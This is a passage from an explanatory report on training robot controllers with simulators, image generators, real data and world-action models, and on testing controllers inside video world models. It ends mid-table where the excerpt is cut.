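The clearest way to test whether combining a simulator and a generator helps is to train four controllers: one with neither, one with only the simulator, one with only the generator, and one with both. *Building Scalable Real-World Robot Data Generation via Compositional Simulation* (Qin, Ma et al., 2026) comes closest to doing this on a real robot.

They recorded 200 real runs across ten tasks and replayed the same motor commands in a simulator matched to their laboratory. They used the resulting pairs of real and simulated videos to train a generator to turn the simulated version into the real one. They then used the generator to make new simulated demonstrations look real, and trained controllers on different mixtures of data, with 30 real trials per task. The table adds up the results for seven of their eight test tasks and gives each cell a symbol.

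| | Without generator | With generator |
|---|---|---|
| Without simulator | s₀₀ = 26% (10 real demonstrations) | s₀₁ not measured |
| With simulator | s₁₀ = 18% (the same 10, plus 200 simulated) | s₁₁ = 77% (the same 10, plus 200 repainted) |

Two numbers summarise such a table. The gain over the better part is

G = s₁₁ − max(s₁₀, s₀₁)

and the interaction term is

J = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

The interaction measures how much more the generator helps when the simulator is also present. The interaction and the combination's gain over its better part can have opposite signs. If the success rate were 20% with neither part, 50% with either one alone and 70% with both, the combination would beat the better part by 20 points, but the interaction would be −10 points because the parts partly do the same job.

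In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the controller scored 18% with raw simulated data and 26% with real data alone. The fairer baseline is therefore 26%, which puts the whole pipeline's gain at 51 points unless the generator alone would have scored above 26%. The interaction is about 85 − s₀₁ points, where s₀₁ is the score the generator alone would have produced. It is positive unless s₀₁ is 85% or more, which is higher than the whole pipeline's 77%.

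The effect is even clearer when the objects start outside the area covered by the real demonstrations. Across six tasks, the controller trained only on the 10 real demonstrations never succeeded in 180 attempts. Adding raw simulation gave 5 successes, and adding repainted simulation gave 78. Both simulated datasets had more varied positions than the real demonstrations, but the controller could make little use of this variety until the images looked real.

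### The missing cell

The generator-only cell is usually empty because a generator alone produces no motor commands to imitate. Without the simulator, LucidSim would also have no terrain, no robot movement and no teacher. Qin and colleagues did test a version of their generator steered by motor commands alone, though those commands would still have to come from another source. It reproduced the arm's movements but invented the viewpoint, the objects and the table. They scored its images as much less realistic than the simulator's own and did not report a controller trained on them.

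A third part can supply what the other two lack. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired video generators with an inverse dynamics model and trained π0.5 on 25 generated demonstrations per task. It then tested π0.5 in simulation, with 100 attempts at each of two tasks.

| Experiment | Neither | Simulator only | Generator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, seven tasks | 26% | 18% | – | 77% |
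| Huang and colleagues (RoboRender), eight tasks | – | 10% | – | 71% |
| Yu and colleagues (LucidSim), five tasks | – | 45%, with random textures | – | 89% |
| Shang and colleagues, two tasks, best generator | 2% and 5% | – | 45% and 71%, with inverse dynamics | – |

No row is complete, and results from one row cannot fill the gaps in another because the robots, tasks and controllers differ. The generator-only result also depends heavily on the generator. Videos from another model, TesserAct, gave success rates of only 1% and 35%.

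### What else could explain a gain

Even a complete table would show the effect of combining the parts only if everything else stayed the same, and the amount of real data, for one, differed. Qin and colleagues' generator had learned from 200 real runs, an average of 20 per task, while the controller in the top left cell had only 10 demonstrations. A controller trained on 20 real demonstrations, probably a fairer comparison, succeeded in 60% of attempts, which reduces the pipeline's advantage from 51 percentage points to 17. But when the objects were moved outside the usual area, that controller succeeded only 7 times in 180, so the pipeline's advantage there remains large.

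The order of training also matters. When Qin and colleagues trained on the simulated demonstrations first and the real ones afterwards, instead of mixing them, success rose from 18% to 31%. Raw simulation now helped slightly, so part of its apparent harm had come from mixing the two kinds of data.

Extra computing could produce a gain too. Yu and colleagues report that generating images took up most of each LucidSim experiment's running time. A developer could spend that time on more random textures or more practice instead. A fair test would therefore give every version the same amount of computing and the same number of samples.

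Some of a pretrained controller's success may come from its earlier training. Shang and colleagues show that π0.5 could hardly do their two tasks before further training. The main results for RoboRender don't include a test of the controller before further training, so the 10% success rate after training on raw simulation could be an improvement or a decline. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by training their main controllers from scratch.

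Prompts that people have adjusted by hand are harder to account for. LucidSim's developers repeatedly reworded theirs, which brought human judgement into the pipeline. For the comparison, they adapted random textures from existing software. They made one allowance for the controller trained with those textures, leaving the orange cone's appearance unchanged so that it could serve as a landmark. But spending as long choosing textures as rewording prompts might have narrowed the gap.

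Many publications don't report enough to separate these effects. The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) finds that a large share of work on world models reports only how closely the generated video matches real video and how often the final controller succeeds. These two measures don't separate the world model's contribution from those of the reward, the training method and the data.

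### Finding the part at fault

When a robot trained by a pipeline misses a drawer handle, any part of the pipeline could be responsible. A developer can start by logging each part's output, including the depth map, mask, prompt, generated image and motor command. Laying the depth map over the generated image would reveal a misplaced handle. But a log can only show that an error occurred, not whether it caused the failure.

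Swapping one part for another, as with RoboRender's video generators, shows whether the choice of that part matters, but not which of its features made the difference. The replacement may also be at a disadvantage if the developers tuned the rest of the system to suit the original.

Substituting a perfect input is more informative. The developer replaces one part's output with the correct answer and leaves the rest alone.

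| Replace | With | If the robot now succeeds, suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Real images of the same movements | The image generator |
| Estimated depth | Exact depth from the simulator | The depth estimator |
| Guessed friction | Measured friction | The simulator's settings |
| The student's actions | The teacher's actions | The student's training or its images |

Nushi and colleagues tested their captioning system, which gave satisfactory captions for 57.8% of 1,000 pictures. Workers corrected the output of one part at a time, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected version. Correcting the word list improved the results by 18%, correcting the written captions by 3%, and correcting the ranking by 27%. The designers had expected the word list to matter most. The *Dream.exe* tests with real recordings and exact depth used the same method.

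Correcting one part at a time can miss faults that occur together. If the handle is in the wrong place and the friction is also wrong, fixing only one may not help, so Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of fixes. This takes more work in a pipeline that makes training data than in a captioning system, which can be run again without retraining, because each change to the data requires training a new controller. Two controllers trained on identical data can also differ by chance, so a single retraining may lead researchers to blame the wrong part.

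### Why good image scores can mislead

Computing image scores takes much less work than training a controller, but the scores can miss small errors that matter to a robot. In RoboRender's 416 by 240 pixel frames, a handle 20 pixels long and 5 high takes up about 0.1% of the image, so a generator could misplace it and still get nearly everything else right.

*WorldArena* combines 16 measures of video quality into one score. Shang and colleagues found that this score's correlation was 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the value of the videos as training data, and 0.360 with success when the model planned the robot's actions. The last two figures are uncertain because those tests included only six models. The model TesserAct scored higher than another model, WoW, on plausible contact, perspective and following instructions, but WoW's videos trained much better controllers. WoW scored higher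 on a narrower measure, how closely the arm followed the correct path.

*World-in-World* (2025) likewise concludes that control over what happens in the video matters more than visual quality. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a model with limited realism can still be useful for planning. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) added tests on a real robot, where several models had almost no success despite doing better in simulation.

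*GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested how well many image measures predict a video model's ability to evaluate controllers. Image quality, consistent objects and correct perspective were good predictors, while a score for the quality of physical interactions was much less reliable. Measures that do not penalise a model for ignoring the robot's actions can favour bad models. These results concern testing controllers, though, and a model that ranks finished controllers correctly may still produce poor training data.

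### Can language models find the fault?

Researchers have begun to automate the search for faults, but mainly in systems of language-model agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of logs from failed tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The task for a language model is to identify both from the log.

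*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on short logs, averaging 9 steps, and long logs, averaging 29.

| Model | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
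| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models often find the right agent but usually miss the decisive step in a long log. The published percentages suggest there were only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by one log on the last measure.

More complete logs make it easier to find which part of a system caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures, along with each agent's inputs and outputs and the system's setup. With all this information, their method identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step with changed inputs raised step accuracy to 33.3%. A developer of a robot pipeline would benefit from saving each part's inputs as well as its outputs.

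Even the experts who labelled these failures did not always agree on which step was decisive. Their initial agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Chen and colleagues also assign blame according to whether the system could still recover. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent fails to check it despite being told to, they hold the second agent responsible. By that rule, a video in which a mug floats upwards would be the fault of the filter that let it through, even if the developer could fix the problem more easily in the generator.

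These accuracy figures may not carry over to robot training. The agents' logs are mostly text and describe one attempt at a task, while a robot pipeline produces thousands of videos and then a controller trained on all of them. A slight but consistent error in where the generator draws handles would run through the whole training set, so there might be no single decisive step to find.

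## Would more simulation, more real data or one large model do as well?

Each part of a pipeline can introduce faults. Developers could avoid some of them by dropping the image generator and simulating much more, by recording more data from real robots, or by training one large model to do every job. All three approaches produced notable results in 2026, but they can only be compared roughly because the robots, tasks and scoring differed.

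### More simulation, without generated images

The best evidence for simulation alone comes from MolmoBot, the controller that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained in simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes the training data as 1.7 million demonstrations of six kinds of task on two robots. As in RoboRender, a scripted planner carried out each task. When the planner dropped something, it started again. The data included both the failed attempt and the retry, so the controller had examples of recovering from a mistake.

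MolmoBot's images came from an ordinary renderer. The developers randomized textures, lighting, friction and camera positions, and they describe no image or video generator. But MolmoBot still depended on other AI models. Its scenes came from a collection of about 232,000 simulated interiors that Kim, Pumacay and colleagues built for training and testing robots (*MolmoSpaces*, 2026). A language model planned 110,000 of these, including museums and cat cafés. MolmoBot's developers drew on a pool of more than 200,000 scenes, which must have included many of the language model's. The language model's scenes were the least reliable in a test of whether doors and drawers moved properly, with a pass rate of 65.2%, compared with 93.7% to 99.1% for the other sets.

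MolmoBot used no real robot data, but it benefited from real photographs because its controller started from a vision-language model trained on them. The developers froze the controller's image encoder so that it would not adapt to the quirks of simulated images.

In the real-world tests, a robot arm had to put one object in or on another, such as a banana in a bowl. The main comparison was with a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. The developers also used MolmoBot's data alone to train a controller with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts in each place.

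| Place | MolmoBot | π0.5, real data | π0 design, simulated data | π0, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 27% | 60% | 3% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 10% | 23% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 57% | 50% | 13% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| Average | 79.2% | 39.2% | 46.7% | 9.2% |

The last two columns are the most informative because they compare controllers with the same design but different training data. The controller trained on simulated data succeeded about five times as often as the other.

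The camera's position explains part of this. Both rivals' developers had fine-tuned them on the DROID dataset, and in the kitchen the camera stood where it usually does in that dataset. There MolmoBot beat π0.5 by only two successes in 30 attempts. In the other three places, π0.5 succeeded in just 31% of attempts. Coping with an unfamiliar camera position is useful, since people will set up robots differently, but it is a different ability from grasping well. The paper calls MolmoBot's results state-of-the-art, while on its website Ai2 more cautiously calls them "competitive" with π0 and π0.5.

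The results for opening doors were much worse. The controller opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. On a real wheeled robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults spoiled several of these runs, and two of the three doors had handles on the right, which were rare in the training data.

Ai2's researchers attribute their success to scale and diversity, but their experiments give clear support only for scale. More demonstrations improved real-world grasping. Adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping, and adding more environments made little difference. With 30 real attempts per version, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

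If this result holds, an image generator that supplies new kitchens may add little to a controller that has already learned from many real photographs. RoboRender had a large advantage over random textures, but with only 10,000 simulated runs. MolmoBot had 170 times as many, and that scale may partly make up for less realism. Researchers could test this by repainting some of MolmoBot's data and training a second controller on it. *MolmoB0T* does not include this experiment.

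### More real data

A recording of a real robot folding a shirt shows how the shirt actually moves, which a simulator can get wrong, so many companies are collecting recordings instead of improving simulators. Understanding AI describes operators in China who wear virtual reality headsets and steer humanoids as they open fridges and sweep up rubbish. Other workers do everyday jobs in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning by workers with cameras under their cap brims, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

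*Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a large model for robots and vehicles, indicates roughly how much data each method yields.

| Method | What it records | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Images and the robot's own movements | 3,553 hours in ABC-130K, 2,976 in AgiBot-World, 350 in DROID |
| Handheld gripper | The gripper's path, with no robot present | 67 hours in the data for Cosmos 3 |
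| Head-mounted camera | Video of both hands, with the positions of the head and finger joints | 41,300 hours in the data for Cosmos 3 |

Remote control produces the most directly useful data but takes the most work. The MolmoBot team estimates that a demonstrator records only about 20 minutes of robot movement per hour, because of mistakes and time spent resetting the scene. At that rate, 10,000 hours of data would take about 15 person-years. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each recorded hour would cost $60, excluding the robot. MolmoBot's simulated data cost $2 to $5 per hour in rented computing, not counting the work of building the scenes and objects.

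Robots could record data while doing useful work. But a robot has to be fairly competent before anyone will put it to work, and making it competent takes data. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

A small amount of real data can help a lot on a narrow set of tasks. When Qin and colleagues trained a controller without any simulation, it performed much closer to their full pipeline with 20 real demonstrations per task than with 10.

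The main argument for real data is that contact, cloth and liquids are too hard to simulate. Understanding AI attributes the simulated hammering hand's awkward grip partly to imperfect friction in the simulator, and adds that the grip probably would not have worked in reality. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than the people who build simulators.

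Those builders reply that a simulator does not have to be exact. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise MolmoBot, says his team bet that enough variety would overcome the gap between simulation and reality. Pathak argues that a controller trained in enough different simulated worlds and bodies will handle reality as one more variation. His company reports that after the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator, its model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

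Randomizing a simulator's settings can help when its equations are right but a value is wrong, such as a drawer's unknown friction, because the random values can include the real one. It helps less when the equations leave something out. No friction setting makes a rigid block crumple like a shirt, so randomizing friction cannot prepare a robot for laundry. Skild's example concerns walking, where simulation already worked well. MolmoBot's developers expect that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot works, and they present simulation as a way to reserve real recordings for tasks that are hard to simulate or script.

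### One model for video and action

DreamGen uses one model to generate a video and another to infer the motor commands. A world-action model does both jobs in a single network, and it does them while the robot is working. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present such a model from NVIDIA, called DreamZero. Let o be the images the model expects next, a the coming actions, h the past images and current joint readings, and c the instruction. The model learns the joint probability

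p(o, a | h, c) = p(o | h, c) · p(a | o, h)

The first factor is video prediction and the second is an inverse dynamics model, so they match DreamGen's two steps. During training, the network learns to remove noise that has been added to recorded video and actions together. The researchers expect this to keep the actions consistent with the video.

DreamZero controls a robot by predicting 1.6 seconds of video and the matching motor commands, which the robot carries out. Real camera images then replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors do not build up as they do when a controller practises inside a world model.

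Ye and colleagues started from a version of Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500 hours of remote-control recordings of a two-armed wheeled robot, and separately on DROID for the Franka arm. All the tests used new places and objects. Except in the last row, the scores below are average task progress, which gives partial credit.

| Test | DreamZero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
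| Wheeled robot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Wheeled robot, new tasks such as untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks fully completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

NVIDIA ran these tests on its own model. The lead on the wheeled robot is substantial, especially since the rivals had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On the Franka arm, the last row amounts to nine completed attempts out of 40 against five, a difference too small to rely on.

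DreamZero also beat π0.5 in a test by researchers at Ai2, a competitor. On 1,000 simulated grasping attempts, DreamZero succeeded 44.3% of the time and π0.5 18.1%. MolmoBot succeeded 93.5% of the time, but it had trained in the same kind of simulated house as the test used.

More varied data helped DreamZero, though it did not clearly help MolmoBot. DreamZero scored 50% on simple tasks after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, and 33% after training on 500 hours of repetitive ones. It can also learn from video without motor commands, but such video trains only its image prediction. With 12 added minutes of video of people doing nine new tasks, its score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, but the standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gain is not firmly established.

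Most failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then followed accurately. A better video model might therefore improve the robot's performance, and the 14-billion-parameter version did score 50%, against 21% for the 5-billion-parameter version. But Ye and colleagues expect trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. The model's memory covers only about six seconds. It also needs a lot of computing power. A basic version took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, and even after extensive optimization the model needs two of NVIDIA's high-end GB200 processors to update its plan seven times a second. Ordinary vision-language-action models can update more than 20 times a second on consumer hardware.

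### The pipeline moves into the training data

Cosmos 3 combines more jobs than DreamZero. It can answer questions about images, generate pictures, video and sound, predict the result of a robot's actions, infer actions from video, and control a robot. NVIDIA argues that connecting separate models for these jobs is wasteful, because understanding a scene and predicting what will happen in it depend on each other. The company reports that a version fine-tuned on DROID ranked first on three robot-control leaderboards at the time of submission. One of these, RoboArena, uses real robots. The rankings show that the model controls robots well, but they don't show whether combining the jobs is the reason.

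Pipelines still supply much of Cosmos 3's training data. Its developers simulated scenes of robots, traffic, warehouses, people and colliding objects because ordinary video contained too few examples. For other training clips, one AI model estimated depth, a second separated the objects, and a third wrote the descriptions. In a quarter of the middle stage of training, the model learned to turn inputs such as depth maps, edges and masks into realistic video, as the generator in RoboRender does.

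NVIDIA also plans to use Cosmos 3 to generate training data for other robots, and eventually whole training environments. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) describes some world models as data generators and others as controllers. One large model can therefore replace several parts of one pipeline and serve as a part of another. DreamZero is the better example of working without a pipeline, since its robot training used only real recordings, but it relied on a video model that someone else had trained and on 500 hours of remote control.

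### The Berkeley argument for systems

Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that systems combining several parts would remain the best way to get the most out of AI. One reason they gave is that redesigning a system is often faster than training a new model. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%, while a system that samples many answers and tests each one might reach 80%.

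This is partly true of robot pipelines. PhysWorld could use Google's Veo 3 without training a video model, and Ai2 could generate a new dataset for each question about diversity. But this saves less work than it would for a chatbot, because developers still have to retrain the controller after each change.

Developers also combined separate parts because this gave them more places to intervene than a single model does. They can filter the output of one part before it reaches the next, or change a simulator's friction directly. DreamZero's predicted video does at least show what the robot is about to do, so a separate program could in principle stop a bad plan. To save time, the robot version of Cosmos 3 doesn't convert its predictions into viewable images, so it doesn't allow this check.

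Zaharia and colleagues also pointed out that applications have different budgets. MolmoBot's data took about 6,500 processor-hours to generate. NVIDIA trained the smaller Cosmos 3 model on 1,024 newer and faster processors, which together run for that many processor-hours in less than six and a half hours. Generating the simulated dataset therefore takes far less computing than training such a model from scratch, although training the controller adds to the total. The difference matters much less to a laboratory that downloads Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA has released openly. The same simulated data can also train small controllers for cheaper hardware. Ai2's smallest has 108 million trainable parameters, but it succeeded in only 37% of attempts in the kitchen.

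The best argument against pipelines, which Zaharia and colleagues acknowledged, is that the parts are hard to tune to work well together when some of them, such as a search engine or a physics simulator, cannot be trained along with the rest. In a single network, training adjusts every part to the others. Ye and colleagues make the same point about robots. But they mainly compared their model, DreamZero, with vision-language-action models, so the results do not show whether it would beat a separate video model and inverse dynamics model trained on the same recordings.

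So far, the 2024 argument has held up better for producing training data than for controlling the robot. Even NVIDIA, which argues for a single model, used simulators and specialised models to prepare its data.

The table compares the approaches. Its last column cannot rank them, because the tests differ.

| | Pipeline with generated images | More simulation | More real data | One large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
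| Real data needed | None for the task, but about 130,000 real robot clips for RoboRender's generator | No robot data, but real images for the vision model | Thousands of hours for a general controller, 20 demonstrations per task for a narrow one | 500 hours for DreamZero; 5,360 robot hours for Cosmos 3, plus much other video |
| Computing | Simulation, plus 4 to 69 seconds for every 81 frames in RoboRender | 6,500 processor-hours for MolmoBot's data, plus training | Mostly training the controller | Over 1,000 processors to train Cosmos 3, and two to run either model |
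| Human labour | Connecting the parts and checking their output | Building scenes, objects and planners | About three hours of work per hour recorded by remote control | Collecting varied recordings and preparing data |
| Suitable tasks | Rigid objects and doors whose appearance varies | Walking and moving rigid objects | Cloth, liquids and complicated contact | New tasks that do not need high precision |
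| Strongest evidence | RoboRender: 57 of 80 attempts, against 16 with random textures | MolmoBot: 95 of 120 attempts, against 47 for π0.5 | Qin and colleagues: success rose from 26% to 60% when real demonstrations doubled | DreamZero: 39.5% progress on new tasks, against 16.3%, in NVIDIA's tests |

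## Can tests in generated worlds replace tests on real robots?

These approaches are hard to rank partly because testing a real robot takes so long. Someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, watch the next one and record the result, so most laboratories stop after a few dozen attempts. Developers have therefore begun to run finished controllers inside video world models, which need no resetting, to find out which controller is best before testing on a real robot.

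### How little ten trials tell

Suppose a robot opens a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

Comparing two controllers takes even more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. If two controllers each have a true success rate of 55% and each is tested ten times, their success counts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%, a laboratory needs about 350 trials of each controller. If each trial takes three minutes, testing both controllers on a single task takes about 35 hours.

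*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) states that most studies report 20 to 40 trials. It adds that repeated trials from the same starting position can end differently, because a controller may react to small changes in lighting or an object's position.

### How a generated test works

In a generated test, the controller acts inside a world model as it does in practice, starting from a real picture and an instruction. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

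The controller does not learn from the test result, so testing does not train it to exploit the world model's errors, as reinforcement learning can. But the errors remain, so a developer who tests a hundred versions of a controller and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose score those errors inflate.

To validate such a test, researchers run several controllers both in the world model and on real robots, then compare the two sets of success rates. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

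r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

where x_i is the real success rate of controller i, y_i is the predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks only at the order. If the test puts controllers i and j in the wrong order, their violation v_ij is the difference between their real success rates, |x_i − x_j|. Otherwise it is 0. The measure takes the worst violation for each of the n controllers and averages them:

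MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j v_ij

A value of 0 means that the order is right. Swapping two controllers that are almost equally good adds very little.

Here are two invented tests of the same three controllers.

| | Real success rate | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Controller B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Controller C | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.87 |
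| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |
| Average error | | 32 points | 7 points |

Test 1 is perfect by both measures, although every predicted rate is half the real one. Test 2 comes much closer to the real rates but swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 10 points. The violations are therefore 0, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.067. A developer choosing a controller would prefer Test 1, but Test 2 would be more useful to a customer who wants to know how often the robot will fail.

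### Eight versions of a controller in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind controller for a two-armed robot. It used Google's video generator Veo 2, fine-tuned to predict the views of four cameras from the robot's planned movements. The controller ran in a closed loop, responding to the generated images. Each of the 80 combinations of scene and instruction ran for eight seconds, and people judged the videos. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish.

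The researchers compared the results with real trials (they ran more than 1,600 over the whole study). The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions nearly correctly and correlated strongly with the real rates, but were too low.

The team also used an image editor to change the starting pictures, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A second version of Veo filled in the other three camera views, and the researchers then built the edited scenes on real tables. For the best controller, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least, the cloth more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation was 0.86, but with so few points it could be that high by chance.

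The videos can also show why a robot fails. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the controller reached for a more familiar banana. But in a comparison of five versions of the controller, all did so poorly with unfamiliar objects that the test barely distinguished between them.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes with a hazard and used a language model to select the useful ones. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter could reject those without running the robot. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the generated robot touched a person's hand that was close to the block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

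This is a good use of a generated test, since nobody has to put a hand in front of an untested robot to find the problem. But Choromanski and colleagues report only examples. They do not say how many predicted hazards were false alarms or how many real hazards the model missed.

### RoboWorld and its scoring rule

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers from different developers and replaced the human judges. The team trained its world model on the DROID dataset and compared its results with the RoboArena leaderboard, whose real robots have the same arm and camera setup. Eight controllers ran in a closed loop from the first images of real RoboArena trials. The 4,186 generated runs of 30 seconds each, equivalent to about 35 hours of movement on a real robot, took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

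GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 5, and the controllers' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The scoring rule explains part of this. A mug may vanish from the video just as the gripper closes on it, which is no fault of the controller. Jeon and colleagues therefore give partial credit when the video breaks down:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completed the task. |
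| 4 | It nearly did, or the video broke down after it had begun to handle the object. |
| 3 | The video broke down at the moment of contact. |
| 2 | The robot moved near the object but did not handle it. |
| 1 | The video broke down during the approach. |
| 0 | Anything else, such as irrelevant movement. |

A controller can therefore earn four points out of five for a grasp whose outcome is unknown. The rule seems sensible for ranking controllers, because those that regularly reach the right object are usually better, but the average score doesn't measure how often they complete the task. When the researchers counted only completed tasks, the correlation fell to 0.901.

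The choice of judge also affected the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.944 for the scores and 0.876 for completed tasks. The ranking got worse when GPT-4o used the wrist camera to decide whether the robot had succeeded, because that view contains the most visual errors. Jeon and colleagues compared these scoring methods on the same eight controllers, and the method that does best on one set of controllers will often do somewhat worse on another.

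They also used an image editor to move the starting scenes to places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. That leaderboard comes from ordinary surroundings, so the correlation shows only that the ranking stayed much the same when the background changed, not how well the robots would work in a mine.

### HF-WM replays recorded actions

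A world model that learned mainly from successful demonstrations tends to show success, so a bad controller may score as well as a good one. Tu, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026) with a model called HF-WM. They altered recorded robot actions, for example by making the gripper reopen while it was holding something. They then rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. In one of their examples, the model showed a released cup hanging in the air before this training and falling after it.

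The researchers tested HF-WM on six controllers from RoboArena, using the same 90 sessions for each and GPT-5 as the judge. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two controllers whose real results differed by one success in 90, or 1.1 points. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts that difference for only one of the two controllers and averages over all six, which gives 0.002.

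These are the most accurate success rates of the three studies, but the test was easier. HF-WM received the first image and the sequence of actions the controller had chosen in the session. The controller did not run inside the model, so it never received a generated image. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this is prediction that depends on actions, not closed-loop interaction.

Replaying recorded actions differs from running the controller in a closed loop, partly because the recorded actions contain clues about what happened. For example, a second reach for a block suggests that the real gripper missed it the first time. Replay also prevents errors from compounding, because the arm follows its original path whatever the video shows. In a closed loop, if the generated block drifts two centimetres to the left, the controller will reach for the wrong place, and the next images will depend on that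 mistake.

A replay also needs a real run to supply the actions, so it cannot replace that run. It measures how well the world model predicts the results of known actions, which is worth checking before using the model for closed-loop tests. HF-WM's error may not stay small once controllers choose their own actions inside the model.

| | Veo study | RoboWorld | HF-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 8 versions of one | 8 | 6 |
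| Actions | Closed loop | Closed loop | Replayed |
| Judge | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Agreement with real robots | Strong correlation, but success rates too low | r = 0.989 for scores, 0.901 for completed tasks | r = 0.983, average error of 2.4 points |

### What a high correlation can hide

Each of these correlations is calculated from only six or eight points, one per controller, regardless of how many videos were used. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n controllers. For HF-WM, with six controllers, this gives a 95% interval for r of roughly 0.85 to 1.00. For RoboWorld, the interval is 0.94 to 1.00 for the scores, but 0.54 to 0.98 for completed tasks. These intervals are only a rough guide because the calculation treats the controllers as a random sample, which they are not. The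 same caution applies to SimFoundry's average correlation of 0.911.

A high correlation is also easier to reach when the controllers differ widely in quality. Suppose four controllers have real success rates of 5%, 10%, 80% and 85%, and a test predicts 10%, 5%, 85% and 80%. The correlation is 0.99, yet the test ranks both close pairs in the wrong order. It can distinguish good controllers from bad ones, but so could a handful of real trials. Developers more often need to know whether a new version is slightly better than the previous one.

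The predicted success rates can be wrong even when their order is right, as in the Veo study. The error also varies between models and tasks, so developers can't correct every result by, say, doubling it. In Ctrl-World, a controller closed a laptop far less often than it did in reality, while robots in DreamDojo's videos succeed too often. A correction based on picking up fruit may therefore be wrong for closing laptops.

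The test may also be unreliable for a controller that behaves differently from those used to validate it. Suppose researchers validate a world model on eight slow, careful controllers, and the ninth moves twice as fast. The model may have been trained on few examples of fast movement, and its earlier correlation with real results is no evidence of how it will handle such movement. As controllers improve, they are likely to behave in new ways, which may make the test less reliable.

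### When one generator makes both the training data and the test

The problem is worse if the controller learned from the same generator that tests it. Suppose a generator draws the handle in the wrong place on 20% of drawers. A controller trained on its images learns to reach for the wrong place on those drawers, while one trained on real recordings reaches for the right place.

| | Controller trained on generated images | Controller trained on real recordings |
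|---|---|---|
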